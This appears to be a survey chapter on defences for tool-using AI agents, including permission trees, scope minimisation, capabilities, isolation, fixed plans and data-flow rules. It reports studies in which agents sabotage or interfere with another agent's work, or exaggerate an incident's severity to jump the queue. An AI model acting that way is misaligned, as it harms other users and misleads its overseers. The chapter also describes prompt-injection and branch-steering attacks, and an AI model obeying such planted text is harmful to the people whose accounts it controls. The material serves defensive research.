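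### AC4A's permission trees

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe an access control system in which the user gives an agent permission for pieces of data, whether the agent reaches them through a connector or a browser. Each app arranges its data in a tree. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days, so permission for December also covers every day in December. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, usually read, write or create:

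- `Year(2026)::Month(December)::Day(10)`, read: the agent may see the events on Thursday 10 December.
- `Year(2026)::Month(December)`, create: the agent may add events in December, but not change or delete existing ones.
- `Year(?)::Month(January)`, read: the agent may see January's events in any year.

When the agent calls the calendar through a connector, AC4A intercepts the call. The app's developer supplies a *permission function*, which takes the name of the operation and the values in the call and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and blocks the call if any remain. For example, it blocks a request for the events on 10 and 11 December if the agent has permission only for the 10th. A dashboard shows the user which permissions were missing.

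The developer also writes the rule for subtracting, because pieces of data can overlap in ways that only the app's makers understand. For example, permission to see a card's last five transactions may or may not cover all its transactions from January. If the overlap is unclear, the rule can treat the need as unmet.

Web pages don't have named operations, so AC4A uses a configuration file that matches parts of a page to data and actions. In Outlook's web calendar, an agent needs read access to the displayed month to see the grid of events. AC4A identifies the month from the page's heading. Before the agent can view the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every listed part that the agent lacks permission for. Sharma and Grossman wrote the Outlook file without Microsoft's help.

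Using the same permissions for both routes reduces the risk that an agent blocked on one will succeed on the other. But while a developer can make the permission function block unknown calls, any part of a web page that is missing from the file stays visible. If Microsoft added a panel of next month's events to the page, the agent could read it until someone updated the file.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with two tasks. In a tic-tac-toe game, the agent could play freely but needed permission to view or delete earlier games. The other task was booking a flight, using Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet:

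| What the agent tried | What it already had permission for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar for June | Nothing | Blocked until the user allowed it |
| Read the calendar for July | Reading June | Blocked |
| Add an event on 29 June | Reading June | Blocked |
| Book flight DL 1847 | Reading all flights | Blocked until the user allowed that booking |
| Read the credit card details | The calendar and flight permissions | Blocked |

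AC4A enforced these limits through both connectors and the browser. The researchers triggered the overreaching requests themselves, so the demonstrations show that AC4A works when someone has described the app correctly. They don't measure how often developers get the descriptions wrong or whether users can manage the permissions.

The flight booking involves three apps, and AC4A checks each of them because the agent contacts each one itself. When one app acts on another, the agent makes no request that AC4A could intercept. Suppose Lena uses Gmail and lets the agent book a flight but not add calendar events. The airline emails a confirmation and Google Calendar adds the flight, so the agent has caused the kind of event it had no permission to create.

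### When the app describes itself wrongly

AC4A relies on each app's permission function to identify correctly what a call does. If the function lists only January for a call that reads through mid-February, an agent with permission to read January can read the extra weeks too. An agent that may read this week's calendar but not next week's can also infer that an event will recur next week if its entry includes the word "weekly". Sharma and Grossman, who give this example, consider it debatable whether this is a flaw in the permission function, but AC4A can't detect it either way.

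Lena's budget review shows how easily a developer could make such a mistake. The paper's sample calendar function works out the date from the start time in the call. A call that moves an event often contains just the event's identifier and its new time. For the move from Thursday to Friday, the function would require write access only to Friday. An agent allowed to change only Friday's events could then move events from any other day to Friday. To prevent this, the function would have to look up the event's original date.

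The same kind of lookup could cover some cross-app effects. AC4A lets developers define their own actions, so a calendar could have one called "contact guests". The permission function would check whether an event has guests and, if so, require that permission as well. Lena could then let the agent move her dentist's appointment but not the budget review, which has guests. This works because the calendar's developer knows that moving an event can send emails. It wouldn't work for an emailed link to the expenses system, because the email app's developer doesn't know what the link will do.

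### The smallest set of permissions for a task

AC4A enforces permissions but doesn't determine which ones a task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate this from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. MiniScope treats one scope as broader than another if it allows all the same operations and more. The researchers found that some Google Calendar scopes allow more operations than a scope with a broader-sounding name.

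The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give the agent more access in total than one broader scope would. Suppose a task needs calls *a* and *b*. One scope allows *a* and two other operations, a second allows *b* and two more, and a third allows *a*, *b* and two others. Choosing separately gives the agent the first two scopes, which together allow six operations, while the third scope covers both calls and allows only four.

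MiniScope finds the best combination with integer programming, a standard method for choosing among options that can't be split. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if the agent gets scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*ₛ be the number of operations that *s* allows. MiniScope minimises the sum of *c*ₛ*x*ₛ, provided that each call in the plan is allowed by at least one chosen scope. It then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have, and checks every call against the approved scopes.

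The researchers tested MiniScope on made-up requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. It added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. When language models chose the scopes instead, the commercial models found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases and the open ones in 20% to 34%. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but MiniScope's calculation is cheaper to run and gives the same result every time.

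Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to check the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered at the time. Six of them requested more than their advertised functions needed:

| Connector | Operations its permissions allowed | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT and Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT and Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT and Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
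| Claude and Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude and Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Google connectors could change and delete emails and events, although ChatGPT presented them as read-only. Removing permissions like these would cost users nothing.

MiniScope can also catch some planted instructions. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope then asks the user for permission to send and delete messages. An attentive user would refuse, but the prompt combines the reply the user wants with the deletion the attacker wants. And if the user had already granted a scope that allowed both, MiniScope wouldn't ask again.

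MiniScope solves the problem separately for each service, so it leaves out the effects one service has on another. For the budget review, it would look for the smallest Google Calendar scope that lets the agent change an event. That scope also lets the agent email Tom, but the calculation leaves this out because it counts operations in Calendar and not the people or apps they affect.

There may not even be a single smallest set. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For about 30% of tasks constructed from Microsoft's table and 3% of those from Google's, several sets were enough and none was contained in another. To read certain project details in BigQuery, a Google database service, an agent can use either of two scopes:

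| Scope | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 |

Counting operations, as MiniScope does, would result in choosing `bigquery`, which lets the agent change more. A user worried more about leaks than damage might prefer that choice. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

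### On whose behalf the agent acts

An agent with permission to use a tool can still use it on the wrong person's behalf, as Mellafe Zuvic showed when LangChain carried out a simulated payout to an attacker. Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call before it runs. The tool must be on the operator's list, any restricted values must be approved, and any amount of money must be below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents the same action from running twice. ScopeGate refuses any call that doesn't meet these requirements. The operator writes the rules where the model can't change them, so planted text can change the account the model proposes but not the list of approved accounts.

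ScopeGate blocked the same payout and all 48 prepared attempts to trick it, which used methods such as lookalike letters and oddly formatted amounts. An earlier version had let through an amount set to "not a number", because that value isn't greater than any ceiling. Then a language model acted as the attacker, using the reason for each refusal to improve its next attempt. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of the model's unauthorised calls, and in a separate test it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These results are encouraging, but the tests were small and the tool's own developer designed them.

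ScopeGate doesn't fully establish on whose behalf the agent is acting either. If a stranger's email persuades the agent to refund an approved customer an amount below the ceiling, the call passes. The rules define acceptable refunds but don't establish that the merchant wanted this one.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead tie each call to the user's request. Their example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the request, and both banks receive it. Each bank uses a language model to translate the request into code, and ordinary software then uses the code to derive the calls the bank should expect.

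If the balance is $1,200, Citi sends the agent that figure with a digital signature and a record of where it came from. The agent passes this to Chase with its payment request. Chase verifies the signature, calculates a quarter of $1,200 and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent asks to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

Unlike AC4A and MiniScope, this system, called PAuth, follows an action from one service to the next. In tests covering banking, shopping, travel and office work, it accepted all 100 legitimate tasks without further approval. It stopped all 634 calls that the researchers had altered, for example by changing the recipient, and referred them to the user.

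The drawback is that each service has to run a language model and read the user's request. If the expenses system took part and Lena asked for a summary of her team's claims, it would treat requests to read claims as expected, but not requests to approve them. If an agent tried to approve one through a connector, the system would prompt Lena to confirm. But an agent that clicked the approval link in her email would reach the site through Chrome, which would send only Lena's cookies and no signed request.

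### Links that carry their own authority

Hardy's answer to the confused deputy was the capability, with which the request itself would carry the authority. According to GNU's *confused deputy*, the problem can arise when naming something is separate from having authority over it. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) illustrates this by comparing two ways of copying a file on Unix. The command `cp a.txt b.txt` gives the copying program two file names, so the program needs authority to open any file the user might name. With `cat < a.txt > b.txt`, the command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access.

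Links between apps work like `cp`. The email app passes Chrome an address, and Chrome adds Lena's cookies. The web standards body W3C says cookies have traditionally followed the model of ambient authority.

For Lena's expense claim, a link that worked as a capability would differ from an ordinary one in these ways:

| | An ordinary link | A link that works as a capability |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | A web address | One expense claim |
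| What it allows | Whatever the site does at that address | Viewing the claim |
| Where the authority comes from | Cookies that the browser adds | A secret code in the link that the site accepts instead of cookies |
| How long it lasts | Until the site changes or removes the page | Until the task ends or Lena cancels it |

Chrome would also have to open the link without Lena's cookies. Otherwise it could still use her full authority, and the limits in the link would have no effect. The operating system would need to tell Chrome which kind of link it was passing on, and the expenses site would have to treat the request as coming from someone who may view only one claim.

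Existing apps don't support this because they were built around plain addresses and cookies. If Chrome dropped the cookies for every link in an email, links that need Lena's session would fail, so each site would first have to create links that carry their own authority.

Some links already work as capabilities, such as password reset links and Google Drive links set to "Anyone with the link". The danger is that anyone who gets such a link can use it. If the expenses system emailed Lena an approval link that worked without her cookies, the agent could find it in her email and use it, and so could anyone who received the email by mistake. It would be safer to email a view-only link and have Lena sign in to approve.

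A system can take back a capability after passing it on if it grants access through an intermediary that it can later switch off. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) therefore reject as a misconception another common worry, that capabilities can't be revoked.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies capabilities to agents that pass parts of a task to other agents. Each capability specifies who may use it, for what purpose, and which data, operations and destinations are permitted. An agent can pass on a narrower capability but never a broader one, and cancelling a capability also cancels every one derived from it. In tests with planted instructions, two open models attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every attempt.

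In a longer test with several turns of conversation, the leakage rate fell from 84% to 20%. The researchers prove that this kind of system can't prevent some leaks. If an agent is allowed to send messages to a place that outsiders can observe, a monitor that doesn't examine the content or amount of data can't stop the agent from leaking secrets there.

Someone also has to label the destinations correctly. One of the researchers' test tasks allows an agent to write an attendee list to an "internal calendar". Lena's calendar would seem internal too, but when Tom is a guest at an event, its notes go to a client.

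### Limits that exist only as instructions

If software can't express a limit, the user can still tell the agent about it. Shane Mac told his agent to report only in the private chat, but it posted in the company's Slack. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tests how well agents keep to such limits when no software enforces them.

In one simulation, two agents each prepare a software release on shared machines. Written instructions assign each agent its own release, but the system lets either agent cancel or restart the other's. In the competitive version, an agent's reward is 50 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2, where *S*₁ is its own score and *S*₂ is the other agent's. An agent that scores 0 while the other scores 100 gets a reward of 0. If it sabotages the other release so that both score 0, it gets 50.

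Kanchi varied whether a list of possible actions included the ones against the other agent's release, and whether it stated their effect. The agents could use the necessary tool in every version. The table shows how many of 52 runs included an action against the other agent's release:

| Reward | Action listed? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
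| Competitive | Yes | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes, with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |
| Own result only | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Yes, with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The same instruction held completely in some versions and failed in every run of another, so a user who tested an agent under one set of conditions could easily overestimate its reliability. Few people would reward their own agent for beating a colleague's, but screens routinely show what a button does, as in "Approve and pay".

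Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never crossed the limit in 100 runs across both of Kanchi's simulations. This is a clear improvement, though each condition had only 10 or 20 runs, and Opus may have recognised that it was in a test. The models mostly explained their refusals by saying the action would be harmful or unfair, and less often by saying the release belonged to someone else. An agent that reasons this way might cross a limit when doing so looks harmless, for example by reading a file in a folder Lena had told it to leave alone.

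The second simulation has two agents handling security incidents with deadlines. Without enforcement, Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek did so in 24. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 of Sonnet 4.5's runs and 14 of DeepSeek's. When software blocked every action on an incident assigned to someone else, interference and missed deadlines both fell to zero.

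However, the software couldn't stop an agent from exaggerating the severity of its own incident to get help first, and agents still did this occasionally. In one run, where a language model checked each action instead of the software, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline. The checks looked at which incident an action named, so they missed effects on a different one. A calendar permission has the same weakness if it covers only Lena's event but not the room booking that moves with it.

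### The objections

#### The work for app makers

Every app in AC4A needs a tree, a set of actions, a permission function and a rule for subtracting permissions, and someone has to keep them up to date. Sharma and Grossman consider this the system's biggest practical limitation. Other people can write the descriptions for web pages, but those descriptions may stop working when a site changes its design. MiniScope avoids most of this work by using existing OAuth scopes, so its permissions can't be more precise than those scopes.

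It makes sense for app makers to start by describing actions that spend money or give other people access, and they can describe the rest later. A confirmation page for expense claims, for example, would help even if no other app changed.

#### The number of choices

Narrower permissions usually mean that users are asked more questions. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that users would have to confirm between 18% and 60% of them, with more cautious users confirming more. A user simulated by a language model had to confirm about a quarter as often as if each operation had needed separate approval.

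AC4A can turn a sentence such as "let the agent see my schedule for July" into a permission for the user to review. Its YOLO mode grants the agent whatever it turns out to need. The researchers say this mode isn't secure and only provides a record of what happened. Software that predicts the user's answers would also reduce how often the user is asked, but it would make some wrong decisions.

Agents can choose fairly well among suitable sets of permissions. When Xu offered six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger sets, they chose a minimal one in 99% of decisions. But in 22% of decisions, they passed over an option that was no riskier on any of Xu's four measures and less risky on at least one. A simple program could remove the riskier options before the model or the user saw them.

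PAuth prompts the user less often because the request itself serves as the approval. This works well for a precise request, such as the credit card payment. But if Lena asks an agent to "sort out the conference", the services have little to check the agent's actions against.

#### Needs that emerge during the task

An agent often discovers what it needs only after it has started. Miller and colleagues argue that this is true of software generally, because the right amount of authority becomes clear only at the moment of a request. When a person picks a file to attach, the choice can serve as permission for that file, but if an agent picks the file, the choice doesn't prove that the user wants to share it.

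The agent can instead request permissions as it needs them. Xu simulated 23,448 tasks, each within a single Google service, in which an agent took the narrowest suitable permission at every step. In about 99% of them, the agent ended up with no more access than it would have needed had it known the whole task in advance. Requesting permissions step by step seems to add little unnecessary access within one service, but the simulation didn't cover tasks that move between services.

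Permissions can also outlast the need for them. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping an agent's access small over its lifetime. In AC4A, permissions remain until the user removes them, so if Lena lets the agent edit one event on Friday, it could delete a different Friday event a week later. Permissions that expire after one use would prevent this, but Lena would have to answer more permission requests.

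*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts which permissions a task needs and limits the agent to those before it reads any project text. Instructions planted in that text can't raise the limit, but the agent has to stop if a legitimate task needs more than the system predicted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends judging permission systems by how often they wrongly refuse and how much they burden the user, as well as by the attacks they prevent. If an agent can't finish Lena's expense summary, she will soon be tempted to give it access to everything.

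## Isolation and plans fixed in advance

Narrow permissions work only if someone describes every app correctly. Other defences allow for gaps in those descriptions. They isolate the agent from the user's own computer, separate its connected apps from one another, fix its steps before it reads text from a stranger, or restrict what it may do afterwards.

### A separate computer for the agent

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, with its own operating system, files and apps. Suppose Lena's agent works in a virtual machine where she has signed in only to her email. When the agent clicks a link, the page opens in the virtual machine's browser instead of her usual Chrome. That browser has no cookies for the expenses system, so the link that the agent clicked when it accidentally approved a claim now leads to a login page.

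The agent also gets its own clipboard and files, unless the user shares some. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026), which describes virtual machines for agents on Linux, leaves out shared folders to limit the routes back to the real computer. But an agent often needs the user's files. *SideKernel* (2026), a similar tool for the Mac, shares the folder the user is working in, and the agent can read, edit or destroy anything there. If that folder is synced, deletions would still reach Lena's colleagues.

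A cloud computer gives much the same separation. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents like Codex run each task in a cloud environment with its own copy of the files and limited network use.

A separate user account on the same computer is a lighter option. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a feature that gives agents their own account and desktop, and limits what they can see of the user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* says this is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations. But Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reports that turning on the preview version gave agents read and write access to personal folders such as Desktop, Downloads and Pictures. The agent and the user's apps were therefore still connected through shared files.

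The lightest option is a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies and history. It suits tasks that stay on the web. But if the agent clicks a link in a desktop email app, it may open in Lena's usual profile, because browsers typically open links in the profile she used last.

| Path | Virtual machine or cloud computer | Separate user account | Separate browser profile |
|---|---|---|---|
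| A link uses the user's signed-in accounts | Only accounts signed in there | Only accounts signed in there | Only accounts signed in there, if the link opens in that profile |
| The clipboard carries data to the user's apps | No, unless the user shares it | Usually not | Yes |
| A changed file affects the user's apps | Only in shared folders | Only in folders the account can open | Yes |
| A click lands in one of the user's own windows | No | No, if the agent has its own desktop | Yes, if the agent works on the user's screen |
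| A calendar change emails guests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An emailed link opens another account | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What signing in brings back

The last two rows stay the same because those effects happen on other companies' servers. Suppose Lena signs the virtual machine in to her real calendar and asks the agent to move the budget review. The calendar server receives a valid request from her account, so it emails Tom and changes the room booking, as it would if the request had come from her laptop. Shane Mac's agents also worked on a cloud computer, and one still posted his bank balance in Slack.

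Resetting a virtual machine to an earlier saved state restores deleted files but doesn't unsend the email to Tom, and the calendar program will download the moved review again when it reconnects. *TClone* warns that letting several copies of an agent try a task in parallel can amplify the risks, and that effects outside the copies need separate controls. If five copies of Lena's agent each tried to move the review, Tom could get five emails.

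*Coding Agents in KVM* points out that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine can also steal the tokens that keep it signed in. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The virtual machine holds only a placeholder, and a program outside it inserts the real token into requests to specific addresses. A thief would get only the useless placeholder. The agent could still delete Lena's events, because the program inserts the real token into requests to her calendar.

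Many workplace systems let people sign in with their Google or Microsoft account, so one sign-in can lead to others. If the expenses system accepts Google sign-in, an agent signed in to Lena's Google account might need only one more click to get past the login page.

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues that computers should treat agents as separate users, with their own accounts and a list of permitted network destinations. If someone wants an agent to draft an email but not send it, the paper recommends withholding the ability to send instead of relying on the agent to obey. A separate account on Lena's computer can't do this alone, because the mail server decides who may send. She would also need to give the agent its own account at the service. For example, she could share her calendar with the agent's account and let it view events but not change them.

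### Keeping connected apps apart

In the ChatGPT attacks described earlier, one app could mislead the model about another because the two apps shared a conversation. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own model and memory. Each app and its model form a *spoke*, and a central *hub* carries messages between the spokes.

Suppose the user asks to email a file from a cloud drive:

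1. The hub's model reads the request and the list of apps. It chooses the email app for the task and the drive app to assist.
2. The hub starts the email spoke and gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The email spoke asks the hub for help fetching a file, without learning which apps are installed.
4. With the user's consent, the hub passes the request to the drive spoke in a fixed format.
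5. With the user's consent, the hub passes the file back to the email spoke.

If the hub's original plan didn't include the request, the permission prompt includes a warning. Ordinary software passes the messages along, so planted text can't make it skip the prompt. Users can permanently allow two apps to work together, but IsolateGPT still asks for permission before an irreversible action such as sending an email.

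Isolation also helps when nobody is attacking. In one test, a user gave a medical app details of a heart operation and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description included a request for any personal information already on record. In a version without isolation, the model included the operation in the booking. IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing anything, and after the user refused, the travel app had to ask for the details it needed.

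Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the version without isolation. IsolateGPT showed a permission prompt in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning, and the attack could continue only if the user accepted. That's a large improvement, but in those cases protection depends on the user refusing, and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment accepted some harmful requests despite clear warnings.

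Isolation also slows the agent down:

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several apps | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps working together | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the extra time was under 30% for about three quarters of requests, but 42 of the 103 requests used no apps. For the requests where isolation matters most, the time roughly doubled. The researchers also had the system accept every prompt automatically, so these figures exclude the time a person would take to answer. Newer models are faster than the GPT-4 they used, though IsolateGPT would still need extra planning steps.

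The protection does not cover what happens within an app. A malicious email can still mislead the email spoke about Lena's other emails, and if the email app hands a link to the operating system, the hub cannot intervene.

### Planning without seeing the apps

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) found that an app could mislead the hub itself. A model in the hub receives the apps' answers and decides what to do next. In one test, the user asked for fares from two ride-hailing apps, and the malicious app's answer made the hub report an inflated fare for its rival. In another test, the malicious app's description led the hub to leave the rival out.

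Li and colleagues' system, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), settles the plan before any app can influence it. If the user asks for a summary of a document, ACE works in three stages:

1. **Abstract plan.** A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program using imaginary apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. It doesn't know which apps the user has installed.
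2. **Concrete plan.** Another model matches the imaginary apps to installed ones. It judges each pair separately, so one app's description can't put it off another app. Ordinary software then checks where data would go. For example, it rejects a plan to email bank details if the email app has clearance for personal data but not financial data.
3. **Execution.** Each app runs in its own container with only the access it needs. ACE passes the apps' answers along as data and never gives them to a model that could treat them as instructions.

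None of 1,054 planted instructions made ACE use an app the attacker wanted. With the best combination of models, ACE completed 75.2% of the user's tasks. The rest failed mostly because it chose the wrong app or passed unsuitable values. With GPT-4o in both planning roles, it completed only 47.2%, so today's much stronger models would probably do better.

Better models won't remove all of ACE's limits. It can't let a model read an email and then decide what to do about it. If a user asked ACE to deal with the latest calendar events, as in LayerX's test, it would have to decide how before reading them. The user also has to label sensitive data, because the check can't detect a leak from an unlabelled source.

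### A plan for screens the agent hasn't seen

Planning ahead is harder for agents that work through the screen, because they normally take a new screenshot after every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL, an earlier system for agents that use connectors. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes the whole program in advance. A second model reads the screen and supplies the information the program needs, but can't add steps.

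The planner doesn't know whether a browser will be open or a cookie notice will appear, so it writes a branch for each possibility. Most parts of the program follow the same pattern:

1. **Observe.** The second model describes the screen.
2. **Verify.** A model compares the description with something the planner anticipated, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and answers yes, no or unknown.
3. **Act.** The program follows the branch for that answer. If the branch includes a click, the second model finds the button and returns its position.

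For Lena's request to summarise her team's expense claims, the program might open the email app if it isn't open, search for messages from the expenses system, try a different search if it finds none, and read the amount in each message. It wouldn't include a step for clicking links in the emails, so a sentence in an email couldn't make it click one.

Real plans average 213 lines and about 40 branches, and in a typical run the agent uses only about half of the steps. The researchers give the planner general advice on routine situations, such as cookie notices and failed clicks, so it doesn't have to work them out each time.

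*Control-flow integrity* guarantees that the agent takes only actions that the planner wrote, in an order that the program allows. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, which no amount of training against planted instructions can ensure.

#### Results on OSWorld

Foerster and colleagues used OSWorld, a set of tasks in apps such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the email program Thunderbird. They first ran three ordinary agents with a limit of 15 steps. They then tested the planned version of each agent on the tasks that the ordinary one had solved:

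| Agent | Tasks the ordinary agent solved | Planned version, first try | Planned version, at least one of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS (small, open) | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA (open) | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The paper's headline claim, that the planned version keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, comes from the bottom right cell. A user who gets one try would see about half of that. Repeated tries also help only if someone can pick out the successful one and the failures do no harm, which may be true when changing a font but not when moving a meeting with guests.

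The comparison isn't entirely fair to the planned version, because the ordinary agents might not solve all the same tasks if they ran again. However, the step limit lowered the ordinary Claude's score, which was 37.7% here and 58.1% in published results with 50 steps.

The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19% for small open models, but this comparison gives the planned version three tries and the ordinary model one. Of the 339 tasks that OSWorld could score automatically, the ordinary UI-TARS solved 60 in a single try. The planned version solved 77 within three tries but only 51 on the first.

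The planner matters most. Changing the model that looked at the screen hardly affected the results on the same 60 tasks. Among nine planners tested on 17 tasks, the number solved within five tries ranged from 4 to 12, and GPT-5 did best. Models have improved a lot since then, so the loss is probably smaller now. The planned version used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the ordinary agent.

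#### Steering the agent down the wrong branch

Control-flow integrity doesn't ensure that the second model describes the screen correctly. An attacker can mislead that model so that the program takes a harmful path the planner had already written, which the researchers call *branch steering*. In one test, the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a step for accepting cookie notices, so when the second model found the fake one, the resulting click opened the attacker's website.

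In another attack, the researchers altered the pixels of a banner, without using any readable text, until the second model chose a link to a particular drug even though the user had asked for a database of natural products.

The researchers tried two extra checks. The first compared the proposed click with the web page's underlying structure. It caught six of ten fake notices in standard advertisements and raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks. The second used an independent model to check the screenshot. It caught five of ten fake notices in a more flexible type of advertisement and raised false alarms on three of 17 harmless tasks. The pixel attack got past both checks.

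More serious harm is harder to cause this way. To redirect a payment, the attacker needs a plan that already includes one and must mislead at least two steps consistently, such as finding the recipient field and the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that already reads something and then sends something, and Lena's summary plan includes neither that sequence nor a payment.

Suppose she instead asks the agent to open each claim and check the receipt. The program now includes a click on the link for viewing a claim. If the second model mistakes the approval link for the viewing link, the program clicks the approval link, even with no attacker involved. Both actions are clicks at a screen position, so the program can't detect that it clicked the wrong link.

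Plans that use connectors can fail in a similar way. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which CaMeL was asked to give the user's daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Planted text couldn't change the steps in the plan, but it replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. CaMeL can track where each value came from and check it against a policy, but someone has to write that policy. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out of their screen version because a click has no fixed meaning to write a rule about.

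### Rules on where text may lead

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, uses *mandatory access control*, meaning the agent can't change the rules it works under. It draws a graph of each task, with arrows showing how information moves between the user, the agent and its tools. Each tool has labels for what kind of thing it acts on, whether it reads, writes or runs something, how sensitive the action is, and whether the tool's output is private and whether it is trustworthy.

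Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths. One of its rules blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes if the agent has read untrusted outside text earlier in the task. Another blocks the email-sending tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

A rule that text from an outside invitation may not choose a link to open could look like this. It is a made-up example in SEAgent's notation:

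```
Goal  deny
Path  tool:$A -> * -> tool:open_link
Rule  A.object=="EXTERNAL" AND A.integrity=="UNFILTERED"
```

The first line gives the decision. The second matches any path from some tool *A* to the tool that opens links, and the third limits the rule to cases where *A* brings in unchecked text from outside. If the calendar tool had carried these labels, the rule would have stopped the Zoom attack on Gemini.

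SEAgent also accounts for planted text that takes effect only after a later message, as in that attack. It clears the agent's context after each request. If it later restores any of the old text, it also restores the record of where that text came from.

But the rule blocks more than its description suggests. The graph shows that the agent received the invitation before opening a link, but not whether the link came from the invitation. If Lena asks the agent to check her calendar and then open her dentist's website, the rule blocks the website too. SEAgent can make exceptions for particular addresses, but to enforce the rule as described, it would have to track where the address came from, as CaMeL can.

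SEAgent also gives each tool fixed labels, which works poorly for calendars because a typical calendar tool returns Lena's own events together with strangers' invitations. If the tool is labelled "untrusted", the agent may be unable to move the budget review after looking up when it is. If the tool is labelled "trusted", SEAgent lets a planted invitation through. A connector with separate tools for the two kinds of event would avoid this choice.

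#### What the tests found

SEAgent blocked every attack in two sets of tests. In one of them, AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 0.8% against IsolateGPT. These results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected.

The agent also remained useful. The table shows how often each system made the right tool calls in ordinary tasks:

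| Tools needed | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

IsolateGPT does much worse in tests by Ji and colleagues than in its developers' own tests, where isolation barely reduced accuracy. Ji and colleagues say their tasks are closer to real use than the developers' simpler ones.

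SEAgent raised only two false alarms. Both times, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest removing these false alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could plant text there that SEAgent would then treat as trusted.

If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. A missing rule therefore leaves a gap.

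### The same email link under each defence

Suppose Lena asks an agent to summarise her team's expense claims. The emails contain links for viewing and approving claims, and a stranger's email contains planted instructions to open another website. The table assumes that the virtual machine is signed in only to her email, that IsolateGPT treats the browser as a separate app, and that the planner has written no step for opening links. It also assumes that the mail tool has the "external" and "unfiltered" labels, so the made-up rule applies to it.

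| Defence | Agent tries the approval link by mistake | Planted text asks for another link | Lena later asks to see a claim | Who does the engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The link leads to a login page | The link opens, without her other accounts | Fails until she signs in | The maker of the agent or operating system |
| IsolateGPT | Lena can refuse | Lena can refuse | Works after she agrees | The agent's maker, and app makers for the message formats |
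| Plan fixed in advance | Blocked | Blocked | Works with a new plan, but may click the approval link | The agent's maker |
| Data-flow rule | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked without an exception | The agent's maker, and whoever labels the tools |

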